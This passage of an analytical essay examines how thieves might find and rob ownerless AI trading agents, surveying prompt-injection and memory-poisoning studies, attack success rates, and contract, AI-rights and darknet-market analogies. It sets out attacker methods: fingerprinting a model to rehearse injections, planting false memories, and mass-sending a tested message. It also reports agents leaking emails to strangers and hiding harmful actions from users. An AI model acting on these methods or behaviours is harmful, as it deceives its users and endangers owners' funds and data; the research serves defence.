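Her reasoning could still matter to someone who plans to trick an agent, because a message posing as a bill from the agent's server company contains a lie, while one that simply tells the agent to send money may not. Salmonella's false record of a full transfer looks more like a misrepresentation than much of what the brothers did, so Worsley's trap might be easier to prosecute as fraud, even though it took only a hundredth as much money.

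### What the owners could do

The bots were anonymous, but they had owners, at least one of whom responded quickly. According to Lee (2025), in *In Trial for Taking $25M from Eth Sandwich Bots Yakira on Loss*, a victim named Yakira testified that he woke to learn that all the wallets were empty, and he wrote to the brothers' wallet threatening to go to Coinbase or the law.

The threat didn't work. The Department of Justice says the brothers rejected requests to return the money, and Yakira understood that Israeli police had closed their investigation. But unlike an unowned agent, he could take his complaint to another country, where US prosecutors could name the traders as victims and call them as witnesses.

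Bishop (2025) reports in *MIT Bros Go After 'Sandwichers' In $25M Crypto Heist Trial* that the chief executive of Savannah Technologies, an Israeli firm that lost money, argued with defense lawyers about whether its sandwich trading was appropriate. The brothers argued that their alleged victims had been doing something similar, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Grad Brothers’ Trial Puts Focus on ‘Wild West of Crypto’* (2025). Prosecutors tried to keep several subjects out of the trial, including an allegation that one of the bots might have laundered money, which they called baseless. They also wanted to exclude a victim's proffer agreement, which sets the terms for a person to tell prosecutors what they know.

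An owner with something to hide might rather accept the loss than report it. Jaredfromsubway's operator, for example, could have to give up anonymity to make a formal complaint, after years of taking money from other traders. Torpey warns that even the X account bearing the bot's name may not belong to the real operator. An owner who won't come forward is nearly as convenient for a thief as no owner at all, but the thief can't be sure that the owner will stay silent.

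It is unclear whether the victims' unpopularity affected the result. The case divided people in cryptocurrency and may have divided the jury for the same reason, but Clarke based the decision on the fact that no lie had been proven. An honest unowned agent would avoid the accusation that it had robbed others first.

Much of the evidence didn't depend on the bots' owners. Tax investigators traced the money through the ledger, and the government said the brothers had searched online for ways to launder it and for the crimes that later appeared in the indictment. A witness also read out messages at the trial. If the target were an unowned agent, prosecutors might be able to prove what happened just as well, but it would be harder to find somebody to report the loss and to establish whose money it was.

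The brothers were not convicted, and an acquittal brings no order to repay the bots' owners. But the brothers were still arrested and spent two and a half years facing charges that each carried up to 20 years in prison. A thief might reasonably avoid a bot whose owner could get him prosecuted. After Clarke's decision he might worry less, which would reduce one advantage of having an owner.

### Recognizing an agent that uses a language model

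A thief could use the bait-transaction method to look for the dead man's trading agent, by creating a price difference of the kind the agent trades on and seeing which accounts respond.

One response is weak evidence, because somebody may have been trading anyway. Suppose an unrelated account has a 5 percent chance of making the matching trade by coincidence in each test. The chance that it matches every time is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, after three tests and about 1 in 3 million after five. If each test costs the thief $5 in bad trades, five tests cost $25, a small amount compared with the agent's $2,000.

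But every other program that closes price differences would match too, and most of them are probably ordinary bots. To find the ones that use a language model, the thief needs other clues. A language model generally reacts more slowly than a simple script, although the ledger groups transactions into blocks, which hides small differences in timing. A model may also react differently each time the same event occurs, which makes it harder to identify by its trades and harder to trap than a sandwich bot.

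The trading agent's payments may identify it more reliably. If it pays for inference and its server from the account it trades with, a thief who knows those companies' addresses can see that the account trades all night and buys computing for a language model. However, some of those accounts would belong to human traders who use AI. Nobody seems to have measured how often a thief relying on both clues would be wrong.

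In *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024) tested programs on the simpler task of telling bots from people. They collected 133 addresses that belonged to humans and 137 that belonged to bots. Their best program, which learned from labeled examples, was right 83 percent of the time.

If bots are rare, a classifier with a 17 percent error rate will flag mostly people. Suppose a thief checks 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots, and the classifier is wrong equally often about both kinds. It would correctly flag 83 bots and wrongly flag 1,683 people, so about 95 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to people. If half the accounts were bots, only 17 percent of the flags would be wrong. Each wrong guess wastes an attempt, so the thief would do better to search among accounts that respond to price differences within seconds than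 among Ethereum users in general.

If the agent answers messages, a thief can also try to identify the language model it uses. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a way to do this by sending the model carefully chosen questions and analyzing its answers. With as few as eight questions, the method distinguished 42 versions of models with more than 95 percent accuracy, including when the model ran inside another application with unknown instructions. Once the thief knows the model, he can rent it and practice prompt injections on it in private until one works.

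This accuracy figure is for choosing among known models. It doesn't give the chance of mistaking a person for a model, and the method would need new examples to recognise a model released after the tests. The method also needs replies from the agent, so it would work on one that chats with strangers, as Lobstar Wilde did. The trading agent may never reply to anyone, and the thief would then have to identify it from its transactions.

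### Recognizing that nobody owns it

All of these methods detect programs or models, nearly all of which have owners. If 2 percent of trading agents were unowned, a thief who recognized agents without error and robbed one at random would still have a 98 percent chance of choosing one with an owner.

He would have to look for signs of neglect. Most owners eventually take some profit out, perhaps through an exchange account in their own name, while the dead man's agent pays its bills and keeps the rest. That is weak evidence, because a living owner may also let the money grow.

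How an agent responds to trouble probably reveals more about whether it has an owner. After Salmonella, owners repaired their bots within days. A thief could set a small trap, take a few dollars and come back a week later to see whether it still worked.

Suppose the thief tests 1,000 agents, of which 20 are unowned, and owners fix 95 percent of the other 980 within the week. If none of the unowned agents fixes itself, the trap still works on all 20 of them and on 49 agents whose owners neglected them. Unowned agents now make up 29 percent of his remaining targets, up from 2 percent of those he tested. These invented figures favour the thief, because a capable agent might repair itself, and the test would then miss it. An agent that lost a few dollars might also become more careful before he came back for the rest.

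The 49 neglected agents might suit the thief almost as well, since an owner who hasn't noticed a flaw for a week may not notice a theft for a week either. By then he could have converted the money. But the owners could still go to the police once they noticed, as Yakira did.

The people who trapped the sandwich bots don't seem to have looked for bots without owners. Worsley chose Ethermine because it did the most sandwich trading, and the Peraire-Buenos studied how their targets traded. These cases are good evidence that people can pick out automated traders by their behavior, but they give no sign that people who take money from bots prefer unowned ones. A thief who doesn't care about ownership would have little reason to run a week of tests to check whether a bot has an owner.

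## Experiments in which researchers attacked agents

A thief who has found the dead man's trading agent still has to get it to send him money. The earlier examples assumed that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have attacked agents, usually with prompt injection, to measure how often attempts succeed. The agents had real or pretend owners and little or no real money, but they ran on the same kinds of models and software that an unowned agent would probably use.

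### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues attacked agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for programs that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, ElizaOS bots managed more than $25 million. The researchers gave one agent an X account and a wallet, then posted a reply asking it for a small amount of ether. The agent paid, first on a test network and later with real money.

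Telling the model to treat other people's posts as data rather than instructions stopped this simple attack. But the defense failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer, because the request then resembled something the agent had just done. It may therefore be a weak defense for a trading agent, which makes transfers all day.

The researchers then attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS saves conversations in a database and shows the model relevant parts before it acts. On the chat service Discord, they sent the agent a message containing a made-up record of earlier exchanges, followed by an ordinary question. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When someone later asked it on X to transfer ether, it read the false record and sent the ether to the researchers' address.

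An instruction hidden on a web page normally stops working once the page is no longer in the conversation, but a false memory stays in the database, which the agent consults in later conversations, on other platforms and after a restart. Restarting can even make the problem worse. Lobstar Wilde's owner restarted it by telling it to read its old messages, which would have restored any false records among them.

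The trading agent moves its capital between exchanges, so a false memory that changed one exchange's address could cost it most of its $2,000 in a single transfer. The thief would want to leave the agent's other payments alone, because if the memory also redirected the server fees, the hosting company might shut the agent down before it made a large transfer.

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks work. It has more than 150 tasks, such as transfers and trades, and more than 500 attacks. They tested four models under three sets of safety instructions. The table pools the results from all three sets of instructions for tasks with several steps.

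| Model | Success of instructions in outside data | Success of false memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 55% |

These models are long out of date, but the best of them almost never followed instructions in outside data and still acted on false memories 55 percent of the time. The researchers planted the memories themselves, so a thief's chance of success would also depend on getting a false memory into the agent.

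One set of safety instructions told the model to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. On trading tasks, false memories worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7 36 percent of the time under these instructions and 74 percent of the time under the default ones. An unowned agent has nobody to ask, so it would have to skip the check or stop paying its bills.

Retraining the model worked much better. After the researchers trained a small open model on examples of these attacks, the success rate of false memories on one-step tasks fell from 85.1 percent to 1.7 percent. This defense doesn't need an owner to approve each payment, but someone has to train the model.

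### Agents that obeyed strangers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six live agents. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the results in eleven case studies. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same program as Lobstar Wilde. Two used Claude Opus 4.6, and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the trained model for anyone to run. The agents had email accounts, a chat service and a shell, which let them run commands on their own machines.

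In one case study, the agents mostly obeyed people who didn't own them, running commands, transferring files and disclosing emails on request. One researcher accused an agent called Ash of violating his privacy, said that time was running out, and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for more, it sent the full text of nine other people's emails.

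The agents refused some requests that looked suspicious, such as one for their configuration files, but rewording a request could get around a refusal. One agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email, then revealed the number when the researcher asked for the whole email.

Software can make an ordinary agent take orders only from an owner with a password, but an unowned agent that sells services has to take some instructions from customers it doesn't know and judge each instruction by its content. A thief could also claim to be the agent's owner, and there would be no real owner to contradict him.

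Strangers can cost an agent money without stealing from it, by making it do unnecessary work. The researchers got two agents to keep replying to each other for about an hour, and another request left two scripts running on Ash's machine with no end date. The trading agent nets only $5 a day, so a few hours of extra model use could wipe out its profit.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often. Their setup let strangers into the agents' chat channels, which OpenClaw advises against, though an agent that has to find its own customers would probably do the same. More importantly, the researchers mostly asked for information and computer access, and an agent might be more careful with a wallet.

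### A wallet and a fake bridge

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested agents that controlled a wallet on a private test blockchain. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model, from Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, each tried the same ten tasks once. Six tasks contained planted instructions. These involved a false invoice, an offer of free tokens, a fake trading pool, a request to hand over ownership of a vault, a demand for a fee, and documentation that recommended a fake bridge. A bridge moves cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another, but this one sent customers' deposits to the attacker.

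Most of the attacks failed because the agent didn't follow the planted instructions. Both models ignored the false invoice and the fake pool, and neither paid the fee, but both proposed a deposit to the fake bridge. Haiku reported that it had also tried to claim the free tokens and hand over the vault, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked both attempts. Counting those attempts, the planted instructions worked on Haiku in three of the six tasks and on Opus in one. An agent running on other software might not have had the filter.

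The fake bridge was hard to spot because a real one also takes the customer's money before giving anything back. A review by another model might not have helped. In a separate test, Ghosh had Opus 5.5 review scripted transactions, and it approved all five fake-bridge deposits, even when it was given a simulation of their effects.

Two simpler checks did stop the deposit. One was a list of approved contracts and recipients. The other was Ghosh's guard, a program that controls the signing key, simulates each transaction and refuses to sign if the wallet would lose too much value. The guard would also block a deposit to a real bridge unless someone had approved it in advance.

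If the dead man had installed such a guard, it would have kept working after his death, but nobody could have updated it if, for example, the server company changed its payment address. The guard also has to allow small losses, because honest trades have costs. In Ghosh's scripted tests, a malicious pool took about 1.8 percent of each trade, and the guard stopped the losses only as they approached its limit of $5,000 per session. The test wallet held about $1.85 million, and a guard protecting the trading agent's $2,000 would need a far lower limit.

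Of these experiments, the wallet test most closely resembles the theft of an agent's money, but it is very small. Even if the six tasks were a random sample of attacks, one success in six would be consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to 64 percent. Ghosh also told the agents, truthfully, that they were on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. Both models came from the same company, and Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard.

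### How the rate has changed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger sample, from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the earlier assumption of 1 percent is within the range for leading models of late 2025.

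Most successes in the competition required the agent to take a harmful action and then hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. A thief robbing an unowned agent has no user to deceive, so the 16 percent figure is more relevant. However, the participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real thief would usually know less.

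The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the task. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of prompt injection, reports an average success rate of 19.6 percent when a language model judges the outcomes, with large differences between tasks. VentureBeat reports that one kind of attack never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded.

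Newer models from the leading companies resist attacks better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8.

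Some of the protection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked an Opus 4.8 browser agent about 31 percent of the time before Anthropic's safeguards engaged. The same article describes filters from Meta that cut the attack success rate on a public benchmark from 17.6 percent to 1.75 percent. Anyone can add filters like Meta's to an agent, but an agent that runs its own copy of a model has them only if someone installs them.

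### Weaker models

A rogue agent might run an open-weight model rather than one from a leading company, which could notice the agent and close its account. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of model in 100 scenarios. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, switched off the filters that normally protect the company's Gemini models.

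In each scenario, sixteen copies of an attacking model shared notes and revised their attacks after seeing the results. They had up to 320 attempts. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, for a weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and a stronger one (Gemini 4 Argon). The last three models in the table are open-weight.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 320 attempts |
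|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

A thief wouldn't need the best attacking model to break an agent that runs on one of these open-weight models. The choice of model could also affect an agent's losses far more than the lack of recourse does. By the earlier estimate, having no recourse adds at most about 12 percent to an agent's expected loss, while replacing Gemini 4 Argon with Kimi K3 makes a successful attack about seven times as likely when a strong attacker has 150 attempts. If lacking an owner pushes agents toward weaker models, using those models could be the most expensive consequence of being unowned.

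The table probably overstates the financial risk, because the attacks had harmless goals. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the model to record a blood pressure reading. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, separately from whether it recognizes danger. A model that records the reading might still refuse to send its whole balance to a stranger.

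A smaller test by the same researchers used harmful goals and left Google's filters on. Their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 of 100 in the main experiment. The smaller test also used a weaker attacker and allowed only 25 attempts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the filters.

### From one attempt to thousands

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

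1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, a thief who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On this formula, even a very resistant agent would eventually lose its money to a thief who kept trying.

But real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, with stronger attacks, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured figures were 33.6 percent and 63 percent. Some targets resist everything a particular attacker thinks of, and many later attempts are variations on an idea that has already failed.

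The competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts to get Opus 4.5 to take one of 37 harmful actions, an average of 324 attempts per action. If every attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, participants would have failed to elicit about 7 of the 37 actions. They failed to elicit 24, though an uneven spread of attempts across actions may explain part of the difference.

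A thief could instead send one message to each of 1,000 agents. With a 0.5 percent success rate, he would rob five of them on average. That average doesn't depend on the attempts being independent, but the number robbed would vary much more if the agents all used the same model and software, because a message that worked on one would probably work on many. Similarly, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that a large collection of successful attacks from security testing may be mostly one attack repeated.

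An attack that works on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. When they took the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, 44 to 81 percent succeeded, depending on the model. A thief could therefore practice on a strong model until a message works, then send it to many weaker agents. If he sent it to 1,000 agents, five of them lost $2,000 each, and he kept 90 percent, he would make $9,000, or $9 per message before costs.

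Attacking a single agent repeatedly might be harder in practice than in these experiments. The competition's agents did not remember earlier attempts, whereas an agent with a memory could learn to ignore a thief who kept trying. DeepMind's attackers received a score that showed when they were getting close, but a thief attacking the trading agent might see only whether a payment appeared on the ledger. An owner who noticed dozens of strange messages could pause the agent or move its money, but an unowned agent would have to recognize the attack while reading the messages meant to fool it.

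## Trade without courts: a model, drug sellers and darknet markets

An agent that never falls for a prompt injection can still lose money to a customer who takes its work and doesn't pay, because it can't sue him. Customers couldn't sue the agent either if they paid in advance and got nothing, so they may decide not to hire even an honest one.

### The goods game

Law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) model this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In their "goods game", a buyer and a seller have agreed on a trade, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement. If they don't trade, each gets 1. The buyer values the goods at 6, so if the seller delivers them and he pays her 3, both get 3. The table gives the buyer's payoff first.

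| What happens | No contracts | Enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer takes the goods and doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Seller takes the money and doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without contracts, a buyer whose seller delivers gets 3 by paying and 5 by not paying. If she doesn't deliver, he gets 0 by paying and 1 by not paying. Either way, he does better by not paying, and by the same reasoning she does better by not delivering. So both cheat, and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Salib and Goldstein add that people who foresee this won't bother to negotiate.

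An enforceable contract lets the victim sue. The court makes the cheat pay what he owes, and after legal costs each side has 2. If the seller delivers, the buyer now gets 3 by paying and 2 by cheating. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer gets 2 by paying and 1 by not paying. Both sides therefore keep the contract, and they rarely need the court.

Courts don't have to work every time. Suppose a victim wins with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. The expected payoff from cheating an honest partner is then:

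2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q

This is less than 3 when q is above two thirds. People who sell to strangers for cryptocurrency probably have a much lower chance than that. Victims recovered funds in 7.1 percent of cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026, and an anonymous customer who doesn't pay is probably no easier to pursue than a thief. If the game were played only once, these sellers would be no better off than an unowned agent.

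Repeated trade can partly replace a court. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability p that the same two people will have another chance to trade, and that neither trades again with a partner who has cheated. Honest trading is worth 3 per round, or 3/(1 − p) in total. Cheating once is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p) in total. Honest trading is therefore worth at least as much as cheating when p is one half or more. This gives a customer who will probably need the agent again a reason to pay it, but not a stranger with a single job.

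The effect on an agent's honest income depends on what it sells. The dead man's trading agent can swap tokens through a pool, where a program carries out both sides of the swap or neither, so it could keep most of its $40 a day without a court. An agent that writes market research may not get paid, because a customer who has read the report no longer needs to pay for it. In the model, such an agent gains 2 from each trade when contracts are enforceable. When they aren't, it gains nothing because the sale never takes place, and the public ledger would show no theft.

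### Contract rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with violence between people and future human-level AIs. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and a war leaves each side with 1,000. A single trade earns each side only 3, but they can trade repeatedly and fight only once. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The argument requires that neither side can foresee when the trading will end. If they could, each would want to attack before the other did.

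Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over wrongs such as taking or damaging property, to make this trade possible. Contracts would be worth little to an AI if anyone could take its earnings. Without tort claims, people could force an AI to accept bad terms by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all three rights. Salib and Goldstein think voting rights are probably unnecessary, and they expect rights to privacy, self-improvement and unsupervised copying to make people less safe.

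They cite Portugal around 1600 as a warning. The Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants couldn't recover it, and foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants at all. An agent that is often robbed might lose customers in the same way. A customer who pays it on Monday for a week's work loses the money if a thief empties its wallet on Tuesday and it can't pay for computing.

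With these rights, an unowned agent could sue a thief if it could find them, and nobody could claim its money by first possession. But the trading agent might not qualify for the rights, because the safety argument covers only AIs strong enough to fight back. In *44* (2025), a podcast episode, Salib tells the host, Filan, that a system can be too weak for the argument to apply. An agent with $2,000 and a rented server threatens nobody, so its case for legal rights would have to rest on the benefits of trade.

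A common objection is that rights would make AIs more dangerous, because they could spend the earnings they keep on weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein (2024) reply in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that the law can't deter an AI with no rights, because it has nothing to lose. An AI with property could lose it for breaking the rules. That risk might also deter AI thieves, but only those that had savings and expected somebody to identify them.

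Other critics fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already balance rights against one another, and that officials could still shut down an AI with rights if they followed due process. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further than Salib and Goldstein and give AIs inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need to exist. It discusses the objection that an AI might accept such a deal and break it once it was stronger. One reason it gives for expecting AIs to keep the deal is that they would also want protection from each other. It leaves open how the law should count agents that can copy themselves, which matters here because two copies of a robbed agent might both claim the same $2,000.

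Trade might also end because people have nothing left to sell to AIs. Salib and Goldstein answer with the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the taxes herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees. AIs might hire people for the same reason, even if the AIs were better at everything. Filan objects that the wages could be too low to live on, and Salib agrees that they could.

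Filan also asks whether reputation would provide most of the protection without any new rights. Someone had recently stolen his phone in Britain, and pursuing the matter there would have cost more than the phone. Salib replies that reputation works best among people who deal with each other often, and that in the wider economy it builds on law. He says communities that settle disputes informally, like those in Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, tend to be small and close-knit. Drug sellers provide a test, because many deal with strangers and none can enforce a sale in court.

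### Why robbers choose drug dealers

Bruce Jacobs, a criminologist who has interviewed robbers of drug dealers, told NPR that unarmed dealers are "perfect victims". They can't call the police, they deal only in cash, they are easy to find and bystanders won't help them. An unowned agent fits most of this description, although it is harder to find than a dealer on a street corner.

Jacobs and Wright, in *Street Justice*, explain why robbed criminals rarely go to the police. A report could expose their own crimes, other criminals despise informers, and most police officers care little about criminals' safety. Jacobs and Wright doubt that a promise of immunity would persuade many of them to report. Topalli, Wright and Fornango (2002), in *Drug Dealers, Robbery and Retaliation*, are more hopeful and suggest that police encourage dealers to report robberies by assuring them that they won't be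 punished for dealing. An honest unowned agent has no crime to confess, so it might take up such an offer more readily than a dealer would, if a police force were willing to accept its reports.

People who rob drug dealers accept a higher chance of being killed in return for a lower chance of arrest, according to the publisher's description of Jacobs's book on drug robbers. Topalli and colleagues interviewed 20 dealers in St. Louis who had recently been robbed, and found that they retaliated to protect their reputations, recover their goods and get revenge. Reputation matters because other robbers learn from it which dealers to avoid. Transforming Society describes a similar pattern in Glasgow and the west of Scotland, where dealers who can't call the police or claim on insurance carry weapons and retaliate.

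A victim can retaliate only if he knows who robbed him. One young dealer in *Street Justice* lost his money, drugs and keys to a masked gunman but recognized the man's voice and paint-stained boots. All 52 offenders Jacobs and Wright interviewed had taken part in retaliation, so the interviews can't show how many robbed dealers do nothing. The NPR report has some indirect evidence that the threat of retaliation deters robbers. Tougher gun enforcement had led some dealers to stop carrying guns, and one man interviewed for the report said other people knew this and took advantage.

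Good figures on how often dealers are robbed are hard to find. Goldstein, Lipton and colleagues (1987), in *Drug Related Involvement in Violent Episodes (DRIVE)*, followed 152 male drug users and dealers in Manhattan for eight weeks, and 81 of them were involved in a total of 193 violent events. Across all 152 men, that averages about 1.3 events each, or roughly eight a year. But the count includes other violence besides robbery and users as well as dealers, and about half of the violence seemed unrelated to drugs. In *Violent victimization and the routine activities/lifestyle of active drug users*, about 22 percent of the users surveyed reported being victims of violence. Neither figure is a robbery rate that could be applied to agents.

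Drug dealing has survived these conditions. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?* (Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, 2006) tries to explain why cocaine and heroin became much cheaper in the United States while enforcement increased massively. In its model, a dealer's capacity for violence affects his own costs and those of his rivals. A dealer whom robbers fear may therefore do well in a market that ruins others, but an unowned agent would probably be among those ruined.

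### Escrow and exit scams on darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only through anonymizing software, where people sell drugs and other illegal goods. Dealers never meet their customers, so they can't easily hurt them. Morselli, Décary-Hétu and colleagues (2017), in *Conflict Management in Illicit Drug Cryptomarkets*, note that scholars have called illegal drug markets "stateless" and that moving them online makes violence less likely. An unowned agent's situation is closer to these markets than to street dealing, because everyone uses a pseudonym and cryptocurrency.

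Darknet markets copy eBay and Amazon. A buyer sends the payment to the market, which holds it in escrow until the goods arrive and then pays the seller, minus a commission. The buyer leaves a rating. If the buyer and seller disagree, a moderator reads both accounts and decides who gets the money. In the goods game, escrow stops the buyer from taking the goods without paying and the seller from taking the money without delivering, as long as the moderator usually decides correctly.

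This seems to work fairly well between buyers and sellers. *Conflict and victimization in online drug markets* reports that conflict and victimization were rare among the 49 online drug vendors surveyed. Vendors who had lost everything and quit would have been less likely to take part in the survey. *How and why vendors sell on cryptomarkets* (2020) suggests that buyers and sellers who have come to trust each other may move to direct deals, without escrow or commission. That fits the repeated game, since a regular customer is worth more to a seller than one stolen payment.

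The market itself is the greater danger, because its operators can run an exit scam, in which they shut the site down and keep the money in escrow. The true-crime writer Eileen Ormsby says in README's *Criminals robbing criminals* that exit scams have been "pretty much inevitable" since the closure of Silk Road, the first darknet market.

Empire Market disappeared in August 2020 with 2,638 bitcoin, then worth about $30 million, according to Cryptonewz's *Biggest Darknet Market Allegedly Exit Scams USD 30M In Crypto*. The site had an estimated 1.3 million users, so the average loss was about $23 per user. In July 2025 Abacus Market went offline, and CryptoRank's *Darknet marketplace Abacus Market suspected of $12M exit scam* puts the loss at $12 million. In *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, TRM Labs considers an exit scam the likely explanation but does not rule out that police secretly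 seized the site.

Abacus's deposits suggest why its operators might have left. CryptoRank reports that users were depositing $230,000 a day before they began having trouble with withdrawals. If the market charged a 5 percent commission, it earned about $11,500 a day, and $12 million would have taken nearly three years to earn. Operators who feared arrest might not have expected to last that long. Deposits fell to $13,000 a day within two weeks of the first problems, but this was too late for users who already had money there.

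Operators can also exploit their users' secrets. In March 2024, Incognito Market extorted its own buyers and sellers, according to Krebs on Security's *Incognito Darknet Market Mass-Extorts Buyers, Sellers* (2024). A former insider could similarly extort an agent that was hiding that it had no owner.

Yet the buyers kept coming back. CyberInsider's *Largest Western darknet market Abacus vanishes in suspected exit scam* reports that Abacus's market share rose above 75 percent as its rivals closed. Its revenue grew by 183 percent in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) describes buyers of stolen data and hacking tools moving to smaller shops and channels on the messaging service Telegram. Police are still arresting dark web vendors and buyers, including 354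 in an operation that ran until October 2026, according to Zorz's *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (2026).

The largest of these markets are far bigger than the communities Salib had in mind. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Xinbi Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace serving online scammers, processed at least $24 billion from 2022 until US authorities acted against it in September 2026. So informal order can support trade among many strangers if somebody runs a marketplace for them. Some of the people who run these marketplaces are still prosecuted. *US Sentences Empire Market Co-Creator Over $430 Million Criminal Marketplace* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the co-creator was sentenced to 40 years in prison.

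### What an unowned agent could use

An agent can use escrow without the risk of an exit scam if a program on a blockchain holds the payment and no operator can withdraw it. This works well when the program can check delivery itself, for example when the agent sells tokens or a calculation with a verifiable answer. The program could also take a deposit from each side and destroy the deposit of any side that cheats. In the goods game, a deposit worth slightly more than 2 would be enough, because cheating an honest partner would then yield less than 3.

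No program can reliably tell whether a market research report is any good, so somebody has to judge. One solution is a wallet that needs two of three keys to release the money, where the buyer, the seller and a moderator each hold one. The moderator can settle a dispute by siding with either party but can't take the money alone. Moderators on darknet markets don't ask for identification, so an agent could complain to one as easily as a human seller could, unlike at a regulated exchange. But a dishonest buyer could bribe the moderator, or a thief could set up a fake escrow service, like the fake bridge that fooled Claude Opus 5.5 in Ghosh's tests.

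For work that can be divided, small repeated payments may be simpler. If the agent does a $400 job in 40 parts and waits for $10 after each one, a customer who stops paying gets only $10 worth of free work. At five cents per payment, the fees come to $2, or half a percent of the price.

The agent can also build a reputation by signing all its work with the same private key. Customers can check that every rating belongs to the same seller without knowing who or what the seller is. A new key has no ratings, so the agent may have to charge less at first. It may also do better not to reveal that it is AI. Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets* finds that sellers there have automated their operations with AI and that prospective buyers have reservations about this.

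A thief can also steal an agent's reputation by copying its key. He can then take orders in the agent's name, collect advance payments and disappear, leaving the agent with the bad ratings. If the agent moves to a new key, it has to persuade customers that the new key belongs to the old seller, and the thief can make the same claim about a key of his own. A human seller whose key is stolen has this problem too, but may have regular customers who know him in other ways.

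Reputation has little effect on a customer or seller who is about to quit. An agent that is running out of money might take advance payment for work it can't deliver, and customers who can see its balance on the ledger may suspect this. A recent theft from the agent could therefore damage its business even if it has never cheated anyone.

The agent is weakest at retaliation. It can't hurt anyone physically, but it could publish the thief's wallet address, warn exchanges or offer a reward for his name. It might also try to break into his computer, though that would be a crime and would give its hosting company a good reason to shut it down. Exposure seems to have worked against the thief who robbed Grok's wallet, but he had been careless.

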